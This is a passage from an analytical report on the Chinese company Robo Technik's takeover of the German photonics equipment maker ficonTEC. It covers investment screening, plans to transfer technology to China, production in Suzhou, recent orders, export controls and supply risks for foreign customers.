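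ficonTEC's customers are another reason. The adviser's reply to the exchange for 罗博特科 calls ficonTEC the only supplier of alignment machines for Broadcom's co-packaged optics, with 14 machines delivered. It also reports more than 50 machines ordered by Nvidia since the start of 2024 and deliveries to TSMC. Another customer, the Airbus subsidiary Tesat-Spacecom, makes laser links for satellites. An owner of ficonTEC could learn about these companies' future products from the machines they order, and could decide whom to supply first. The claim about Broadcom comes from the buyer's side, which had an interest in making ficonTEC look indispensable to investors.

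ficonTEC takes part in the EU's Horizon research programme, and German and EU public bodies have funded some of its development work. A government might reasonably ask for conditions before the results of that work pass to a foreign owner.

Much of this evidence is newer than the certificate. Broadcom became a customer in 2019, and Intel, Cisco and Mellanox were already customers in 2020, but Tesat became one in 2021 and TSMC after the first purchase. The large Nvidia orders date from 2024. Given what officials could see in 2020, clearance was defensible, though they could have asked for commitments on research and production in Germany.

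The argument that no review was needed is weaker for the second purchase, because by 2023 ficonTEC had become more important to AI hardware, the law had changed, and a single listed company was replacing a group of investors. Officials might still have approved the purchase, since ficonTEC was already 93.03% Chinese-owned and a prohibition would not have restored German ownership. But a review would have given them a chance to negotiate conditions on the transfer of technology.

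### EU rules in 2026

Under a 2019 EU regulation, member states tell each other and the European Commission about their reviews. The Commission can give an opinion but cannot block a purchase, and the country where the company is based makes the final decision. The regulation began to apply in full in October 2020, five weeks after the ministry issued ficonTEC's certificate.

If an EU country does not review a purchase, other EU members and the Commission can still comment on it for up to 15 months after completion. For the second ficonTEC purchase, that period ended in August 2026.

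In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a replacement for the 2019 regulation. It requires every member state to have a screening system that covers certain sectors, including semiconductors. It applies only 18 months after entering into force, so the 2019 regulation still governs in late 2026. The change will affect Germany less than countries with weaker systems, because buyers of companies that make chipmaking tools already have to notify the ministry under the 2021 list.

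### Whether the United States had to approve

ficonTEC has two American subsidiaries, ficonTEC USA, Inc. and ficonTEC, Inc., and an application laboratory at the University of Central Florida. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments known as CFIUS, can review a foreign takeover of an American business even if the parent company is German. Its power extends to the American part of the business.

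Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. When the consortium signed the first contract, however, a trial programme required filings for some companies that developed or made critical technologies in certain industries, including semiconductor machinery. The current rules require a filing if the American business produces, designs or tests technology that would need a licence for export to the buyer's country. They also require a filing for some purchases by state-backed buyers.

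The known facts suggest that a filing was not mandatory, but they do not rule out a requirement to file. Robo Technik's adviser says the American operation provides sales support and service, which would not normally trigger that requirement. Development work at the Florida laboratory could trigger it if the work involved controlled technology.

The adviser lists only the German certificate among the foreign approvals for the first purchase. It relied on German legal advice to conclude that the second purchase needed no foreign approval, but that advice doesn't settle whether US approval was needed. CFIUS has no fixed deadline for opening a review of a purchase that nobody has reported to it, so it could still examine the ownership of the American subsidiaries.

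## What the takeover changes for optical module production

Chinese companies could already buy ficonTEC's machines before Robo Technik took over. Ownership gives Robo Technik control over the machines' designs, which customers receive them first, and where ficonTEC builds them. In 2025 most of the photonics revenue still came from foreign customers, and evidence of production in China is limited.

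### The plan to copy designs and know-how to China

Robo Technik wants to end China's dependence on foreign equipment for packaging photonic devices. In March 2025 罗博特科's lawyers set out six measures that would follow the takeover:

1. **Design files.** Engineers in Germany and China would use the same design software, with equal rights to view and change drawings. A server in China would hold a synchronised copy.
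2. **Know-how.** Robo Technik would collect the technical knowledge now scattered through ficonTEC's project logs, organise it and store it on a local server.
3. **Software.** Robo Technik's core software engineers would gain the right to access, compile and update ficonTEC's programs, within existing confidentiality rules.
4. **Production.** ficonTEC's staff would help set up a complete production line in China. Robo Technik would receive the drawings and settings for the three-axis and six-axis motion systems and make these parts itself.
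5. **Training.** Chinese engineers would go to ficonTEC's factory to learn how to design, build and adjust the machines.
6. **Research.** Chinese staff would join ficonTEC's development projects, and Robo Technik would open an Asia-Pacific research centre that works with Chinese universities.

The software and the motion systems matter most, because together they perform the alignment. A customer with only the compiled program can operate the machine, but a company with the source code can also change how the machine searches for the strongest signal.

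The project logs probably contain details of customers' products and production methods, because ficonTEC built up its know-how while delivering machines to those customers. The lawyers mention confidentiality rules for the software but not for the logs.

Under the plan, the German headquarters would keep the most advanced research and the high-end customers in Europe and America. A second headquarters in China would make mid-range products at lower cost and serve the Asia-Pacific region. Zhu Huaqiao (朱华侨), one of the managers chosen for the integration, had run a localisation project at a German company's Suzhou subsidiary.

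The companies have begun some of the integration. Robo Technik says it is using its own image-recognition software to cut the cost of ficonTEC's camera systems, and is using ficonTEC's Process Control Master software in its solar equipment. This suggests that the companies share some software, but engineers can use a program on another machine without having all its source code.

### Staff and trade secrets

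Robo Technik warned that the technology could leak. The contracts of ficonTEC's founders and key engineers do not bar them from joining a competitor after they leave. Robo Technik also warned that someone might deliberately keep or copy documents early in the integration.

The lack of non-compete clauses is not very unusual, because a German employer must generally pay a former employee at least half of their previous earnings while such a clause is in force. But ficonTEC has no patent applications on its core technology, so it has little other protection if an engineer takes the knowledge elsewhere.

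In its defence, the company argued that ficonTEC has strict confidentiality rules and that each engineer knows only part of the technology. If so, Robo Technik will also find the technology harder to copy, because it will need many people's cooperation as well as the drawings. The lawyers still concluded that nothing prevented Robo Technik from absorbing the core technology, though engineers would be better placed to judge that.

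The founders, Torsten Vahrenkamp and Matthias Trinker, have stayed so far. A service agreement with ELAS, signed in 2020 and extended in 2022, kept them as managing directors, and Robo Technik planned to extend it again. Vahrenkamp joined Robo Technik's board in September 2025.

### What Suzhou has produced

In December 2023 Robo Technik told the Shenzhen exchange that, if preparations went to plan, Chinese workers would begin assembling base machines in the second quarter of 2024 and installing and adjusting complete machines in 2025. Contractors would do some of the assembly at first. The company expected to need little investment, because workers build the machines largely by hand and mainly need floor space, a clean room, tools and test instruments. Some Chinese suppliers had already quoted lower prices for parts.

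The results for 2024 are modest. Robo Technik counted 61 photonics units in its own production, but more than 40 were feeders, which leaves about 20 machines at most. It sold 12 assembly machines for 50.2 million yuan. Robo Technik was one of ficonTEC's largest customers that year, so some of the 12 may have come from Germany.

At the end of 2025 the only two factories dedicated to photonics equipment were still in Germany. The plants in Suzhou and Nantong mainly made solar equipment, and a site in Estonia could make final adjustments to photonics machines. Most of the key suppliers for the photonics business were in Europe. However, Robo Technik reported that local production cut the delivery time for a telecommunications project from about 40 weeks to 16.

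Chinese assembly therefore seems to have started roughly on time but on a small scale. The company's 2025 production figures do not separate machines built in China from those built in Germany, so they cannot show how far Suzhou has moved from assembling base machines to building complete ones.

中财网, drawing on broker research, reported in September 2026 that the Suzhou site had the potential to make 300 to 400 machines a month. This is an analysts' estimate of capacity, with no company source behind it, and several comparisons make it look doubtful:

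- Robo Technik counted 121 photonics machines in its 2025 production, excluding ficonTEC's output before the takeover. That is about 15 a month from May to December.
- At 300 a month, Suzhou would need only four months to match the 1,200 or so machines that ficonTEC had installed worldwide by the end of 2025.
- At the average 2025 price of 3.69 million yuan, the entire order backlog equals about 660 machines, or roughly two months' work.

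The brokers may be counting feeders and other small units, or describing what the building could hold.

Robo Technik expects to have money for expansion. It planned to list shares in Hong Kong on 29 September 2026 and to raise about HK$4.96 billion after expenses if the shares sell at the maximum price, according to TechNode's *The Race to Mass-Produce Silicon Photonics* (2026). An earlier draft of the prospectus set aside about 80% of the proceeds for the photonics business.

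### Revenue and orders since the takeover

Photonics is now Robo Technik's main business. In the first half of 2026 the group had revenue of 608 million yuan, of which 488 million came from equipment for photonics and semiconductors, 中财网 reported. The group made a profit of about 7 million yuan.

The reported 952% growth in photonics revenue is misleading because the figures for the first half of 2025 include ficonTEC only from May. ficonTEC had another 141.6 million yuan in revenue in the first four months of that year. Including it raises photonics revenue for the first half of 2025 to about 188 million yuan and lowers the growth rate to about 160%.

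Brokers put the photonics backlog at 2.45 billion yuan, about six times the €53.6 million of orders that ficonTEC had in October 2023. Delivering it at the pace of early 2026 would take two and a half years. Equipment for plug-in modules makes up 1.26 billion yuan, so the backlog depends less on co-packaged optics than the company's publicity might suggest. The backlog also includes production lines for optical circuit switches, which route light between fibres without converting it into electrical signals.

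Most of the large orders with a known type of buyer came from companies listed or based in the West:

- In September 2025 a subsidiary of a Swiss company ordered a complete silicon photonics packaging line for about €9.5 million, according to FilingReader's *Robotechnik secures major silicon photonics packaging deal for ficonTEC* (2025).
- On 1 April 2026 a Nasdaq-listed company ordered $35.7 million of alignment machines and services for plug-in silicon photonics, as gmt8press' *Robotechnik Intelligent Technology (300757.SZ) has received 246 million yuan in production orders* records.
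- In July a subsidiary of a company listed in New York ordered about €16.7 million of equipment for making fibre arrays and other optical parts (第一财经's *罗博特科：签订约1.29亿元自动化制造设备及服务订单* (2026)).
- In August a subsidiary of a Nasdaq-listed company ordered $16.2 million of alignment machines (第一财经's *罗博特科：签订约1.09亿元量产化耦合设备及服务订单* (2026)). They are for the pump laser modules used in optical communications, 东方财富网's *罗博特科：签订1.09亿元量产化耦合设备合同 适用于光通讯激光泵源模块技术路线核心环节* (2026) adds.

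Robo Technik itself signed the August contract, while ficonTEC signed the other three. This may mean the Chinese parent is taking a larger role in sales or production, though the signature doesn't show which factory will build the machines.

Two further orders have no identified buyer. ficonTEC sold a second batch of double-sided wafer testers for about €6.1 million in March 2026, according to *Robotech*. Later that month, gmt8press (2026) carried a broker's note about a recent 600 million yuan order for silicon photonics alignment machines, worth about as much as the other five orders combined.

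Robo Technik withholds customers' names because it says disclosure could harm its interests (Robotech, *Announcement on signing a major daily operations contract*). But in answering investors in June 2026, it confirmed that the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries and the glass and fibre maker Corning were ficonTEC customers (东方财富网).

The latest regional figures cover all of 2025 and combine solar and photonics equipment. Mainland China accounted for 291 million yuan, or 31% of group revenue. Taiwan and Israel together accounted for 139 million yuan. That revenue almost certainly came from photonics, because Robo Technik had sold practically nothing there in the previous two years.

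Robo Technik's two largest photonics customers, headquartered in Canada and the United States, accounted for 65% of its photonics revenue in 2025, so Chinese companies accounted for at most 35%. Many of the machines the two customers bought probably went to factories outside those two countries, because Robo Technik recorded much less revenue there than the customers spent.

### What Chinese module makers gained

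Chinese companies were already leading producers of optical modules before Robo Technik gained full control of ficonTEC. The market researcher LightCounting placed seven of them among the ten largest transceiver suppliers in 2023, with Innolight of Suzhou first.

Chinese companies already had access to ficonTEC's machines before the takeover. Huawei was a customer by 2023. Robo Technik and ficonTEC were also jointly serving the component maker Wuhan Yilutong (武汉驿路通), the sensor maker Shanghai Baian (上海拜安) and HG Genuine (华工正源), one of the seven Chinese companies in the LightCounting ranking. Robo Technik's lawyers name these customers but do not say how many machines they bought.

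Chinese companies could already buy photonics assembly machines before the takeover, so its main benefit for China is protection against a future export ban. If Germany or the EU imposed one, Chinese companies without access to the designs would have to rely on the machines they already owned or develop replacements. With the drawings, the source code and trained staff in Suzhou, Robo Technik could try to continue production there.

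A Chinese factory that still needs European motors, cameras or optical instruments could stop production soon after an export ban. Robo Technik was looking for Chinese suppliers before the takeover, but finding a cheaper metal frame is much easier than replacing a precision motion stage. Its plan to make the three-axis and six-axis motion systems itself is therefore a better measure of independence than the number of machines it assembles.

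Control over the order of deliveries is another possible advantage. The backlog holds more than two years of work, so moving one customer forward could delay another by months. Robo Technik could favour Chinese module makers, or a government could press it to do so. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the company has a strong commercial reason to keep its large foreign customers satisfied.

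If production in Suzhou grows, Chinese factories should also get faster delivery and local service. Foreign companies' factories in Asia should benefit too, because this advantage depends on where a factory is rather than who owns it.

### Export controls on the machines and the designs

Clearance under investment rules does not replace an export licence. ficonTEC needs a licence to send controlled goods from Germany to China, even to its parent company.

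The EU's list of controlled civilian goods with possible military uses defines products by their technical characteristics. Its entries for chipmaking equipment mainly cover earlier steps, such as depositing layers, exposing wafers and etching. The list has no general entry for machines that align fibres or package optical modules. A November 2025 update added wafer probers that work at extremely low temperatures, mainly for quantum technology, but ficonTEC's published descriptions do not suggest that its standard testers are in that category.

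Most of the machines therefore probably need no EU licence for sale to ordinary civilian customers in China. A special version could still match an entry on the control list, and authorities can require a licence for unlisted goods if they might serve certain military purposes. ficonTEC has not published export classifications for its machines, so outsiders cannot confirm whether each model needs a licence.

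The same rules cover technology, so emailing controlled drawings to someone outside the EU, or letting them open the drawings on a server, counts as an export. Any controlled files on the shared design system would therefore need a licence. But controls on technology usually follow controls on the product, so if a machine is not on the list, its drawings probably don't need a licence either. That makes investment screening more important, because it may be the German government's only chance to set conditions on the transfer.

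US export rules cover equipment and technology from ficonTEC's American operation, as well as some foreign products made with American technology. They also generally cover German machines shipped to China if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of the value. Ordinary assembly and test equipment often needs no licence for civilian buyers in China, but sales to military users or companies on the US Entity List face much tighter restrictions. Huawei has been on that list since 2019, so ficonTEC might need an American licence to sell it a machine that it can sell freely to HG Genuine.

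### Foreign customers' dependence on a Chinese owner

The takeover also creates a risk for customers in the United States, Europe and Taiwan, including Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC. They now buy important equipment from a supplier whose owner must follow Chinese law and, if the plan goes ahead, may store information about their projects in China.

China's export control law lets the government keep a permanent list of controlled goods, restrict unlisted goods for up to two years, and block sales to particular foreign users. The government could therefore stop machines or parts made in Suzhou from reaching an American customer. If it placed the relevant technology under control, engineers might also need a licence to send improvements developed in Suzhou to Germany.

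A Chinese ban on exports of ficonTEC machines made in China is a practical risk, as the case of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, shows. After the Dutch government intervened in the company in autumn 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and carmakers soon warned of shortages. Nexperia packaged most of its chips in China, whereas ficonTEC still made most of its machines in Germany at the end of 2025. A similar ban on ficonTEC would have done less damage then, but the potential damage grows as more production moves to Suzhou.

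ficonTEC would depend on China to some extent under any owner. Robo Technik says ficonTEC's wafer testers use its own magnetically levitated linear motors. Such motors usually contain rare-earth magnets, and China has required export licences for some types of these magnets since April 2025.

Foreign customers have alternatives to ficonTEC. The four suppliers ranked behind it, none from mainland China, together had about 62% of the 2024 market. But that share covers several kinds of equipment, so it doesn't prove that each supplier could replace a particular ficonTEC machine.

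Changing supplier also takes time. Robo Technik told the exchange that customers seldom replace equipment once volume production has started, because they need high performance and stable output. ficonTEC often helps develop the production process. A customer that switched would have to order new machines, recreate the process, compare yields and perhaps ask its own customers to approve the modules again. Delivery alone usually takes ficonTEC four to five months, so a forced switch could easily take most of a year.

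Political pressure could push customers to start qualifying a second supplier earlier. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 proposed to bar chipmakers that receive federal subsidies from buying Chinese chipmaking tools. Intel, TSMC and GlobalFoundries have all received such subsidies. Whether such a rule covered ficonTEC would depend on how it treated German companies with Chinese owners, but even the possibility gives these customers a reason to start sooner.
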